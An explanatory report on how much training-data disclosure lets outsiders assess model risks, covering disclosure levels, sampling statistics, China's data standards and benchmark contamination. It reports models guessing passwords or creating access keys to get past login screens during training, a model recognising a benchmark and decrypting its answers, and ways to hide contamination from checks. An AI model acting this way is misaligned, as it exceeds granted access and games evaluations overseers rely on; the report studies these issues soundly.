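# How much training data disclosure lets outsiders assess model risks

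## Training data and the levels of disclosure

Training data disclosure is an AI developer's release of information about the text, images and other material used to train a model. The European Union and California now require some disclosure by law, and what developers publish ranges from a single paragraph to a complete corpus that anyone can download. One use of this information is risk assessment, which means working out how the model might fail or do harm.

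An evaluator judging a model's risks might have access to the model and a short description of its training data, such as Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The summary reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. It names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as one source, and also lists licensed datasets, acquired physical texts, and chats from users who sent feedback or allowed the use of their data. The evaluator can tell from this that the corpus covers a good deal of the public web, but not whether it includes the questions on the evaluator's own test or laboratory protocols for growing a dangerous virus.

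### What a training corpus contains

A training corpus is all the data a model learned from, across every stage of training. Few developers publish one in full. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, did so for its Olmo 3 models, and that corpus gives some idea of what unpublished ones probably look like. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a main mix of 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents. Web pages from Common Crawl supply 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, program code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

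Developers select heavily from a web crawl before training on it. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, adult content, length and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then sorted the pages by topic and quality score, and repeated the best pages up to seven times. Two developers who both list "Common Crawl" in a disclosure may therefore have trained on quite different text.

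Commercial developers add licensed collections and their own users' conversations, and they pay people to produce examples and judgements. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, the report accompanying Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes workers who choose between model answers and try to provoke failures. A growing share of training data is synthetic, meaning another model generated it. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a single family of models, about 6.5 trillion of them produced by rephrasing web text. A rephrased page is harder to find later because it no longer matches its source word for word.

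Training runs in stages, each with its own data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large, general dataset. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour with smaller, curated datasets. Olmo 3's post-training used worked examples to imitate, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. The "data" in reinforcement learning is largely tasks, graders and simulated computers, called environments, and the model itself writes much of the text it learns from.

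Many developers now add a midtraining stage between pretraining and post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists leading coding models, including GLM-5 and Composer 2, that were midtrained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Olmo 3 was midtrained on 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the number used in its pretraining. According to the labels in the Olmo team's own breakdown, about 58% of the midtraining data was synthetic, and much of that was math problems, question-and-answer pairs and step-by-step reasoning.

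A dataset's size is a poor guide to its influence on the model, though. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer data out of pretraining partly because such data tends to have an "outsized impact on evaluation results". An evaluator who learns only about the largest training stage may miss the small datasets that most shaped the model's behaviour.

### Five levels of disclosure

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts disclosures by what the developer hands over. Levels 1a and 1b give outsiders documents about the data, and levels 2a, 2b and 2c give them some form of access to the data itself.

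Level 1a is a description of the dataset that covers its size, the kinds of sources, the cleaning steps, and whether it includes personal, copyrighted or synthetic material. In one paragraph of its system card, for example, Anthropic lists its sources as public internet data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and adds that it removed duplicates and applied classifiers.

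Level 1b describes the supply chain: who collected the data and when, with what licence or consent, through which vendors, and on what terms for the people who labelled it. The same card provides a little of this information. Anthropic states that its crawler follows website owners' instructions on whether crawling is allowed, and that the company works only with crowd-work platforms that share its belief in fair pay. It does not name the platforms or give pay rates.

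Level 2a is a membership query, in which an outsider submits a text and the developer says whether it was in the training data. A novelist might submit a novel, or a tester an exam question. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires this. They also warn that membership is a fuzzy concept. A developer that searches only for exact wording will miss paraphrases and translations, and can truthfully answer no even if the training data contains them.

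At level 2b, outsiders can access a sample of the training data. Alongside the full Olmo 3 data, the team released a sample of about 150 billion tokens for researchers with less computing power. Web pages make up 76.9% of the sample and 76.1% of the full mix, so the sample reflects the overall proportions fairly well. It is unreliable for studying rare content because it contains only 104 million of the 3.87 billion documents. Under simple random sampling, any particular document would have less than a 3% chance of being included.

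Level 2c is full access. Olmo 3 is again the example, since its team released the data for every stage and the larger pools from which it drew the pretraining and midtraining mixes. Even this release is incomplete, because the released mixes are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled, and the midtraining data includes reasoning text from Google's Gemini, whose own corpus Google keeps private. Not every developer can release this much. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) points out that publishing a corpus that includes private data may expose developers and researchers to serious legal and ethical risks. A developer can instead give a chosen evaluator full access in confidence.

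Descriptions are easy to write but hard to check. Nobody can find out by querying a model whether people consented to the use of their data or what the labellers earned. A model can also retain a text without reproducing it, so an evaluator who fails to extract a passage learns little about whether it was in the corpus. In practice, checking a level 1 disclosure usually requires level 2 access.

### Outside evaluators and their questions

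The people who might use these disclosures have different ways of getting information from a developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes external auditors, whom the developer hires, from third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. A hired auditor can negotiate access in the contract, and a regulator may have legal powers to demand it. Everyone else, usually including academic researchers and rights holders, mostly works with what the developer chooses or is legally required to publish.

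Four questions recur among them:

- Contamination: did the corpus contain the questions or answers of the tests on which the developer reports scores?
- Bias: does a skew in the data explain why the model treats some groups of people worse than others?
- Dangerous capabilities: which data taught the model, say, to plan a cyberattack, and did the developer try to remove it?
- Provenance: where did the data come from, by what path, and with whose permission?

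Shen and colleagues match a longer list of aims to the lowest level of disclosure that would serve each. The main entries are these:

| Aim | Minimum disclosure |
|---|---|
| Know whether the corpus includes personal information | 1a and 1b |
| Find out whether one's own name and likeness are in it | 2a |
| Assurance that the data is of good quality | 1a and 1b |
| Assurance that the data is representative | 2b or 2c |
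| Assurance of copyright protection | 2a |
| Assurance of compliance with copyright and licensing law | 1b |
| Assurance that test questions are not in the corpus | 1a |
| Check whether particular test questions are in the corpus | 2a |
| Know how the developer treated data workers | 1b |

In the two rows on test questions, the disclosure needed depends on whether the evaluator trusts the developer. An evaluator who does can rely on the developer's account of its filtering. One who wants to check needs at least a membership query, and needs access to the corpus itself to confirm that the answers to the queries are correct. The table has no row for dangerous capabilities. Shen and colleagues mention "dangerous answers" once, as something that better data might prevent, but they assign no level to the task of finding the source of such answers. They also argue for their minimum levels without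 having tested them in a trial where evaluators attempted these tasks at each level.

### Testing the model or examining its data

An evaluator with access to the model can simply test it, and might fairly ask what the data would add.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing a model only through its inputs and outputs leaves too much out. Testers can try only a small share of the possible inputs, and the results depend on which ones they choose. A test can therefore confirm a failure but can't rule out failures on untried inputs. A developer who knows the test in advance can also adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. The paper argues that access to data and other development records helps auditors design better tests, gives them clues about likely problems and lets them trace a problem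 to its source.

A case from Anthropic's system card supports this. While training Mythos 5.1, staff reviewed some of its computer-use environments. A small fraction of the tasks opened on a login screen but supplied no password, and the environments unintentionally rewarded the model for guessing common passwords such as "admin123" or, in more extreme cases, for creating new access keys to get past the screen. Staff then built a test with simulated computers that had not shown this fault in training. Every production Claude model they tested, including ones already released, tried to guess credentials in 100% of runs. Mythos 5.1 went further in about 20% of runs and tried to hack around the obstacle. A wider audit found that around half of the computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or made it possible.

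A behavioural test could have caught this problem earlier, but staff knew to write it because they had reviewed the training data. This evidence comes from insiders with full access, however, and they reviewed a set of reinforcement-learning tasks. An outsider would have found no hint of the problem in Anthropic's one-paragraph description of its data or in a sample of the pretraining text.

The company also acknowledges the limits of its behavioural testing. Its main automated audit runs about 4,100 sessions per model, mostly in English, with limited coverage of very long tasks and of several models working together. The company adds that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of sessions to characterise well.

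Access to training data also helps outsiders judge how far to trust a test score. Researchers who study reinforcement learning often start from models whose weights are public but whose earlier training data is secret. According to Ettinger and colleagues, if such a model's midtraining data included the test, rewards unrelated to the correct answer can raise its score as much as rewards for correct answers. The researcher would credit the new method for the improvement, and without the data it is hard to rule out that the model had already seen the test.

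Cen and Alur take the opposing view, that a model's behaviour matters most and data is only indirect evidence of it. The same corpus can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, learning algorithm and settings, and these models may differ in accuracy, fairness or robustness. An auditor who has only the data therefore cannot say with confidence how the finished system behaves, whereas each answer from the trained model is direct evidence. They conclude that auditors should at minimum be able to query the model, and that they often don't need access to the whole development process. Such access may also expose trade secrets or private data.

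Those who want more disclosure concede part of this. Shen and colleagues write that a representative dataset is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an unbiased model, because a developer can correct a skewed corpus during training, for example by giving more weight to minority views. Cen and Alur concede in turn that queries reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or care, which matter for legal responsibility, and they think that examining how a company acquires and cleans its data can encourage better practice.

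The objection is strongest against an evaluator who has the data but not the model. An evaluator with both can draw hypotheses from the data and test them on the model, which is roughly what Anthropic's staff did with the login screens. The objection also applies unevenly to the four questions. Bias and dangerous capabilities are matters of behaviour, so the model provides the direct evidence, and the data helps in deciding where to look and what to fix. Contamination and provenance are facts about the corpus, so the direct evidence is in the data and the records of how the developer obtained it, while a suspiciously high score or a passage recited word for word is indirect evidence.

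## What a summary of a corpus keeps and loses

Any description of a corpus is much shorter than the corpus, so many different corpora fit the same description. "Mostly English web pages, about 10 trillion tokens, duplicates removed" could be true of a corpus that includes a test's questions and of one that doesn't. A summary is a function s that assigns a text s(C) to each possible corpus C, and an evaluator's question is a function q that assigns an answer q(C). The summary settles the question only if corpora with the same summary always have the same answer, meaning that q(C) = q(D) whenever s(C) = s(D). If two corpora have the same summary but different answers, a reader who has only the summary can't tell which answer is right.

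A summary can still provide evidence on a question it doesn't settle. If a developer reports that a tenth of its corpus is biology papers, the corpus is more likely to include a protocol for growing a virus than if it were all legal contracts.

### Sufficiency and Blackwell's ordering

Statisticians call a summary sufficient for a particular question if, once you know the summary, the rest of the data tells you nothing more about the answer. If someone tosses a bent coin 100 times, the number of heads is sufficient for estimating how bent the coin is, because the order of the tosses adds no information about that. The number of heads is not sufficient for working out whether ten heads came up in a row, which depends on their order.

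In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell extended this idea to comparing two sources of information. An "experiment" here is any procedure whose result depends on the unknown state of the world, so reading a data summary counts as one. Blackwell called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person using the first can do at least as well as a person using the second. He proved that this holds whenever someone with the first result can reproduce the second from it, by calculation or by adding random noise. That person can do at least as well because they can always produce the second result and act on it.

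In 1951 Blackwell could prove the converse only for a world with two possible states. The statisticians Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) sets out the modern version, which calls the reproducible result a "garbling" of the original. One source beats another for every decision-maker exactly when the second is a garbling of the first.

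A developer computes a summary from the corpus, so the summary is a garbling of the corpus and can't be more useful than it to anyone. Likewise, a list of source types made by shortening a table of web domains can't be more useful than the table. The theorem doesn't account for the time it takes to read a corpus, or for the risk that publishing one exposes private data, trade secrets or dangerous text. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) remark in *What's In My Big Data?* that OpenAI's or Google's data is so large that an outsider given it would hardly know where to begin. A short summary may well be more useful to a busy reader, but only because it saves them work.

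Blackwell's ordering also leaves many pairs unranked, including some pairs of disclosure levels. Full access (level 2c) lets an evaluator compute the level 1a statistics, run membership queries and draw samples, as Shen and colleagues note. It does not replace supply-chain information (level 1b), because documents rarely come with their licences or a record of what their labellers were paid. An evaluator also cannot derive the answer to a membership query from a table of domain shares, or the table from the answer, so which is more useful depends on the question.

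### Two corpora with the same summary

Suppose corpora A and B each hold one billion documents, slightly more than the 930 million that Elazar and colleagues counted in the open corpus RedPajama. The two corpora are the same size and draw the same share of their text from each web domain, but they differ in 250 documents, which are harmless pages in A and harmful instructions in B. Experiments on data poisoning, in which someone plants documents to corrupt a model, suggest that so few documents can matter.

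The printed tables could match even if the shares differed slightly. A table that rounds each domain's share to the nearest 0.01% can be off by up to 50,000 documents per domain, so B could have 250 extra documents from one site and its table would usually be the same.

A level 1a description cannot distinguish A from B, because it includes only quantities that are the same for both. A description of the filtering doesn't help if the developer ran the same filters on both and the filters missed the harmful documents. Level 1b information distinguishes them only if the harmful documents came from a separate source, such as a vendor that supplied nothing to A.

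A membership query (level 2a) works for an evaluator who already has the text of one of the 250 documents, or text close enough to match, but it is little use for finding documents the evaluator doesn't know about. Shen and colleagues see the same difficulty in checking whether a developer has disclosed all of its data, since the checker must first know what to test for.

With full access, the evaluator has all 250 documents but still needs to find them. Elazar and colleagues built tools that can count and search across more than 35 terabytes of text, so looking for a known phrase is practical. Finding harmful content whose wording is unknown requires a classifier, and its output is hard to use when the target is so rare. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand would flag about a million documents in B, of which at most 250 would be the harmful ones.

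### How large a sample has to be

Whether a sample (level 2b) separates A from B depends on its size. If a fraction p of the documents is harmful, n documents chosen independently at random are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one harmful document is 1 − (1 − p)^n. To reach 95%, the sample needs about 3/p documents when p is small.

| Harmful documents in a billion | Chance that a sample of 4,000 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
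|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.1% | 12 million |
| 10,000 | 4% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 33% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 (a prevalence of 0.1%) | 98% | 3,000 |

A sample of 4,000 documents is good for detecting content that makes up a thousandth of the corpus but nearly useless for detecting the 250 documents in B. Reading 12 million documents at a minute each would take 200,000 hours, or about a hundred working years.

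These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every harmful document on sight and the documents are chosen at random. A reviewer who recognises only half of the harmful documents needs a sample twice as large. If the developer picks the documents, an outsider can't assume that the choice is random.

A large public sample can reveal a group of similar documents, even though it provides almost no evidence about whether the corpus contains one particular text. Olmo 3's public sample would probably miss any one document, but if 250 harmful documents were scattered through the full corpus, a random sample as large as the public one would include at least one of them with a probability of 99.9%.

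An evaluator who knows where to look can also sample fewer documents, so a description of a corpus can be more useful as a guide to sampling than as a disclosure in its own right. Suppose the developer labels documents by topic, a million of them concern virology, and all 250 harmful ones are in that group. The prevalence within the group is 0.025%, so a sample of about 12,000 documents from it has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful one. Without the labels, the evaluator would need a sample a thousand times larger. The labels alone would not reveal the problem, and neither would a sample of 12,000 documents from the whole corpus.

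### China's sampling rule

China's standards for generative AI include numerical sampling tests for training data, whereas most disclosure rules require prose. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, required providers to draw at least 4,000 items at random from the whole corpus and check them by hand, and at least 96% had to pass. Providers also had to run keyword filters, classifiers or similar tools on at least 10% of the corpus, with a pass rate of 98%.

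The successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the sample sizes and pass rates but applies them separately to each type of data, so a provider that trains on text, images, audio and video checks at least 16,000 items by hand. These numbers are now in an appendix of assessment methods marked "for reference", whereas TC260-003 included them in its requirements.

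An item fails if it contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. The standard defines this mainly through a list of 29 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, intellectual property infringement and invasion of privacy. The list has no separate entry for instructions on making weapons or hacking computers.

If a provider checks a sample of 4,000 items and needs a 96% pass rate, the sample can contain up to 160 failures. If 5% of the corpus is bad, the sample contains 200 failures on average, and the corpus fails the check more than 99% of the time. At 4%, it passes about half the time. At 3%, it passes almost always, so a corpus of a billion documents could easily pass with 30 million bad ones.

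The automatic check is stricter, and its sample is so large that chance hardly affects the result, but it counts only the material its keywords and classifiers detect. If they miss half of the bad material, a corpus that is 3% bad appears to be 1.5% bad and passes both checks.

Corpus B also passes both. A 10% sample of B would contain about 25 of the 250 harmful documents, and the pass rate allows two million failures in a sample of that size. The threshold is the problem here, because a provider who found all 25 would still pass.

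The standard's test for personal information has no such tolerance. The assessor draws at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and the corpus fails if even one contains personal information without the person's consent or another legal basis. If one item in a thousand breaks this rule, the corpus fails about 98% of the time. If no sampled item breaks it, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.075% of all items do, which could still be 750,000 in a corpus of a billion.

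Numbers like these are easier to check than a statement such as "we applied filters to remove harmful content", because a second assessor with access to the corpus can draw a new sample and compare the results. But outsiders benefit little from this. Under TC260-003, a provider could carry out the assessment itself, and the report went to the authorities when the provider registered its service. The Georgetown University centre that translated the 2025 standard says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the competition among Chinese developers. A published count of failures would be more useful to outsiders than a pass mark. For instance, 37 failures in 4,000 would put the share of bad items at 0.9%, give or take 0.3 percentage points.

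The standard also bars any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. A source can be a domain name, a data provider or an open-source dataset. A provider that treats each domain as a source may have millions to check, while one that treats a whole web dataset as a single source needs only one check, in which the good sites can offset the bad ones.

### The long tail of web domains

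*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) counts 15.9 million domains in C4, a widely used English web corpus, and 45.2 million in Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. A list of the largest sources covers very little of such a corpus. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) ranks the 25 largest websites in C4 by tokens. Google's patent archive is first, and the others include several newspapers. Elazar and colleagues found that the most common domain supplies under 0.05% of C4's pages, so any 25 domains together supply less than 1.25%.

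The largest sites are also unlike the others. Longpre and colleagues classified the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each of three corpora (C4, Dolma and RefinedWeb), then did the same for 2,000 domains chosen at random. From the two sets they estimated the make-up of each whole corpus:

| Kind of site | Share of the 2,000 largest domains | Share of random domains | Estimated share of C4 tokens |
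|---|---|---|---|
| News and periodicals | 50.0% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Organisation and personal sites | 12.7% | 71.2% | 48.5% |
| Blogs | 3.9% | 15.1% | 23.2% |
| Encyclopedias and databases | 11.1% | 0.4% | 3.5% |

Someone who saw only the 2,000 largest domains might think C4 was largely news, when close to half of it comes from the sites of organisations and individuals. These estimates are rough. The last figure has a margin of about 13 percentage points, and the random sample included only domains present in all three corpora, which may favour better-known sites. The gap is still far too wide for these errors to explain. A list of the largest sources can therefore mislead readers about proportions as well as leave out particular documents. A developer could avoid misleading readers about proportions by classifying a random sample of domains and reporting estimates for the whole corpus,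 as Longpre and colleagues did.

According to Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the EU's template asks for a longer list, the top 10% of domains by size of scraped content. For C4, that would still omit about 14.3 million domains. How much text the omitted domains hold depends on the corpus. *OmniCorpus* (2024), which describes a corpus of web pages with their images, reports 16 million domains with an average of 137 documents each and a median of 4. The smaller half of the domains therefore supplies at most 32 million documents, about 1.5% of the total. An evaluator estimating proportions could safely ignore those domains, but they could contain the 250 documents that another evaluator is looking for.

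A short list of hosts works better for a narrow corpus. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic websites, 37 hosts supply half of the tokens from ordinary web pages. The largest host supplies 9.3% of those tokens from 0.09% of the documents, so a list that ranked hosts by document count could omit it.

### Proportions and particular documents

If replacing 250 documents in a billion would not change the answer to a question, the question is about proportions, and a summary could answer it. Examples include how much of the corpus is in English, is news or was generated by another model. A short table can give all of these shares, provided that the developer computed them over the whole corpus. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of RedPajama's documents were duplicates, which nobody could have learned from the document count alone.

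A summary can lose small groups. A language with 10,000 documents in a corpus of a billion makes up 0.001% of it, which most tables would round to zero, yet a few hundred more or fewer documents could change how well the model handles that language. An evaluator concerned with the language needs a table that reports it separately, or access to the documents.

A risk depends on particular documents if replacing 250 documents could reverse an evaluator's conclusion about it. Examples include the risks from a leaked exam, a virus protocol or a novelist's book. A summary of proportions can't show whether the corpus contains any of these, however many domains it lists. To find out, an evaluator needs a membership query if the text is already known, and otherwise a very large or well-targeted sample, or full access.

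## Checking whether test questions were in the training data

A summary of how much training data came from each type of source can't show whether test questions were included, because that depends on the particular documents. This is still one of the easier things to check about training data, because the evaluator already has the text to search for.

### How a leak raises a score

Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of the questions it has never seen on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models). If a fifth of the benchmark's questions were in its training data and it gets 95% of those right, its score is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%. In general, leaked questions add c(b − a) to the score, where a is the accuracy on unseen questions, b is the accuracy on leaked ones and c is the leaked share. Here they add seven points, which would put this model ahead of a better one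 that scores 65% with no leak.

An outsider who sees only the 67% score can't work out the true accuracy of 60% without knowing c, the share of questions that leaked. If b, the accuracy on leaked questions, is 95%, the true accuracy would be about 64% if 10% of the questions leaked and 55% if 30% leaked.

Safety tests have the same weakness, but the direction of the error depends on the test. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, which can include ordinary software skills. Skill at software tasks was a key component of the "Medium" level in OpenAI's Model Autonomy risk category (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). If questions from such a test leak into the training data, the model looks more dangerous than it is. The developer may then restrict it needlessly, or miss a real jump in the next model's capabilities because the score was already high. A leaked refusal test makes a model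 look safer than it is. If a model refuses 95% of the harmful requests it saw in training and 60% of new ones, and a fifth of the test requests were in its training data, its measured refusal rate is 67%, higher than the 60% for new requests.

### Matching word sequences

Developers usually search for leaked questions by matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. If a question and a training document share a long enough run, the developer counts the question as leaked or deletes the document. Raising n reduces false matches on common phrases, but the search then misses more questions in which someone changed a few words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods that seven developers had disclosed and found values of n from 10 to 20.

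In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the largest public search of this kind. They built a compressed index of 46 terabytes of text that can count a phrase's occurrences within seconds. They took up to 1,000 questions from each of 24 benchmarks, cut each question into overlapping 50-character strings, and looked up every string. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings appeared somewhere in the corpus. The table gives the percentage of dirty questions in two open training corpora, the Pile and DCLM-baseline, and in two Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025.

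| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Snapshot 2025-05 | Snapshot 2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
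| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage rather than the questions about it. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match may only mean that the corpus includes the Wikipedia article. The MMLU and ARC figures are better evidence of a leak because they count the questions themselves. Across all the benchmarks, 82.6% of the dirty entries in DCLM-baseline appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% appeared without the answer.

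The two snapshots also differ greatly, so an outsider who knows only that a developer used "Common Crawl", without the version, can't use figures like these to estimate the leak. The figures all miss some leaks because the search requires an exact match, including capitalization.

### Finding the same question in other words

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for duplicates that exact matching misses. They define a semantic duplicate as a training example that shares the logical core of a test question, so that learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question. For example, one test question asks for a function that finds the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and a training example asks for the largest sum of any contiguous stretch of a list. The two problems share little wording, but the same algorithm solves both.

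Researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They used an embedding model to convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. For each test question, they took the 100 closest matches in each dataset and used a language model to judge whether they were duplicates. The language model found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Translations into another human language made up 1 to 2% of the duplicates. The most common duplicates, 63% for CodeForces and 43% for MBPP, stated the problem differently but had the same algorithm.

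How much of this counts as contamination is debatable, because MBPP includes tasks, such as computing the volume of a sphere, that any large collection of code will contain. In a check against human labels for the CodeForces search, the language model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. At that rate, 100 unrelated candidates would almost always produce a false match. The team had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, and the CodeForces figure depends heavily on that recheck. The team also searched very little of the pretraining data and may have missed many duplicates there.

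The evidence that standard filters miss duplicates is clearer. Spiesberger and colleagues ran published decontamination methods on the duplicates they had confirmed, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them. They also found that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had reported a score on this benchmark and has since fixed the error.

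To measure the effect on scores, the researchers fine-tuned three small models on 10,000 ordinary post-training examples. They then repeated the training with 500 of the examples replaced by duplicates of 125 questions from MuSR, a set of murder-mystery puzzles. After ten passes through the data, the second version of each model scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than the first on 125 other MuSR questions, which had no duplicates in the data. For the Olmo model, part of this gap arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse late in training. The number of duplicates per question matched the rate the researchers had estimated for MBPP. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so the experiment shows how duplication at that rate could affect a score but doesn't measure its effect on Olmo 3's own scores.

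If the effect is real, it undermines the usual correction, which is to drop the leaked questions and score the model on the rest. Suppose duplicates raise accuracy on the unleaked questions in the earlier example from 60% to 70%. The reported score becomes 75%, and dropping the leaked questions lowers it only to 70%, which is still ten points too high. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest also reporting a second benchmark from the same field, since a gain on only one would be suspicious.

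### Testing without the corpus

Most outsiders can use the model but can't see its training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reviews several methods that use a model's outputs to check for test questions in its training data.

One method uses the order of the benchmark's questions. A model trained on the benchmark's file may have learned which question follows which, and will then assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. If the order is arbitrary and the model wasn't trained on the file, the published order should have a higher probability than all 99 random shuffles only one time in a hundred, so the method has a known rate of false alarms. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, it works only if the file appeared in the corpus often enough, and it can't detect questions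 that reached the corpus one at a time through forums and blogs.

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. A common method checks the least probable words in the text. Unseen text usually includes a few words to which the model gave a very low probability, and text from the training data should include fewer. According to Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, flawed evaluations have held this research back. In some standard trials, the texts from the training data also differed from the unseen texts in other ways. If one group is older, for instance, a method can score well just by telling old text from new. Membership is also hard to define, since a page that was never in the training data may share many sentences with pages that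 were.

In a completion test, the tester gives the model the first half of a passage and checks whether it produces the second half word for word. Success does not prove that the passage was in the training data, because models can sometimes complete passages they were not trained on. Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens, collected 50-token passages that the models could complete, deleted those passages from the data, and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the passages when the researchers had deleted only exact copies, but about 1% when they had deleted all text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a passage.

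The researchers found near-copies in the original data for every surviving passage they looked up, so these passages were not a sign of creativity in the models. Most of those that survived the strictest filter were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. A completion is therefore good evidence that something very similar was in the corpus, as long as the passage is distinctive. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the set-up on another model, many of the memorised passages were software licences and similar standard text, which are not distinctive.

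Liu and colleagues also showed how a dishonest developer could exploit the gap. They took texts too recent for the models to have seen, made up to 2,000 garbled copies of each, and trained existing models on the copies. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, learned to reproduce a target text exactly even when every second token in the copies had been replaced at random. A developer could train on a benchmark this way and truthfully report no n-gram overlap.

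A negative result is even weaker evidence, because a developer can fine-tune a model not to reveal its training data, as Zhang and colleagues point out. They also discuss canary strings, which are unique codes that benchmark creators add to their files so that developers can filter them out. A model that can recite the code has probably seen the file, but copies of the questions elsewhere on the web often lack the code, so a model that can't recite it may still have seen the questions.

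Comparing scores on questions from before and after the end of data collection is simpler and often more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues recount that, after OpenAI had reported no contamination, GPT-4 solved all ten Codeforces problems in a set from before 2021 and none in a more recent set. With so few problems, a difference in difficulty could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. Dates can also show that a test was not in the training data. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the model's training data ended. Similar older problems could still have been in the data. The exam is a clean test only for models whose training data ends before it opened in March 2026, and Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1.

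Disclosing training data would not reveal leaks that happen while a model is taking a test. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how a model can come across the answers in its search results, because papers, blogs and code sites have published them. In some cases Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

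### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and scores on it became standard in model announcements. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave two reasons for no longer reporting those scores.

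The first was faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and judged that 59.4% had serious flaws. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the bug report, so they rejected correct fixes.

The second was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they could recall. All three reproduced the human-written fix or details of the problem text for some problems. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the problem's identification code.

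The two faults interact because bad tests lower the score of a model that relies only on skill, while a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the function name that the problem doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them drew on the project's later release notes.

OpenAI's evidence shows that leaks occurred, but not how large they were. The company could have searched its own corpus but did not report how many of the problems it contained, and it had no access to the other two companies' data. It also did not estimate how much the leaks had raised scores.

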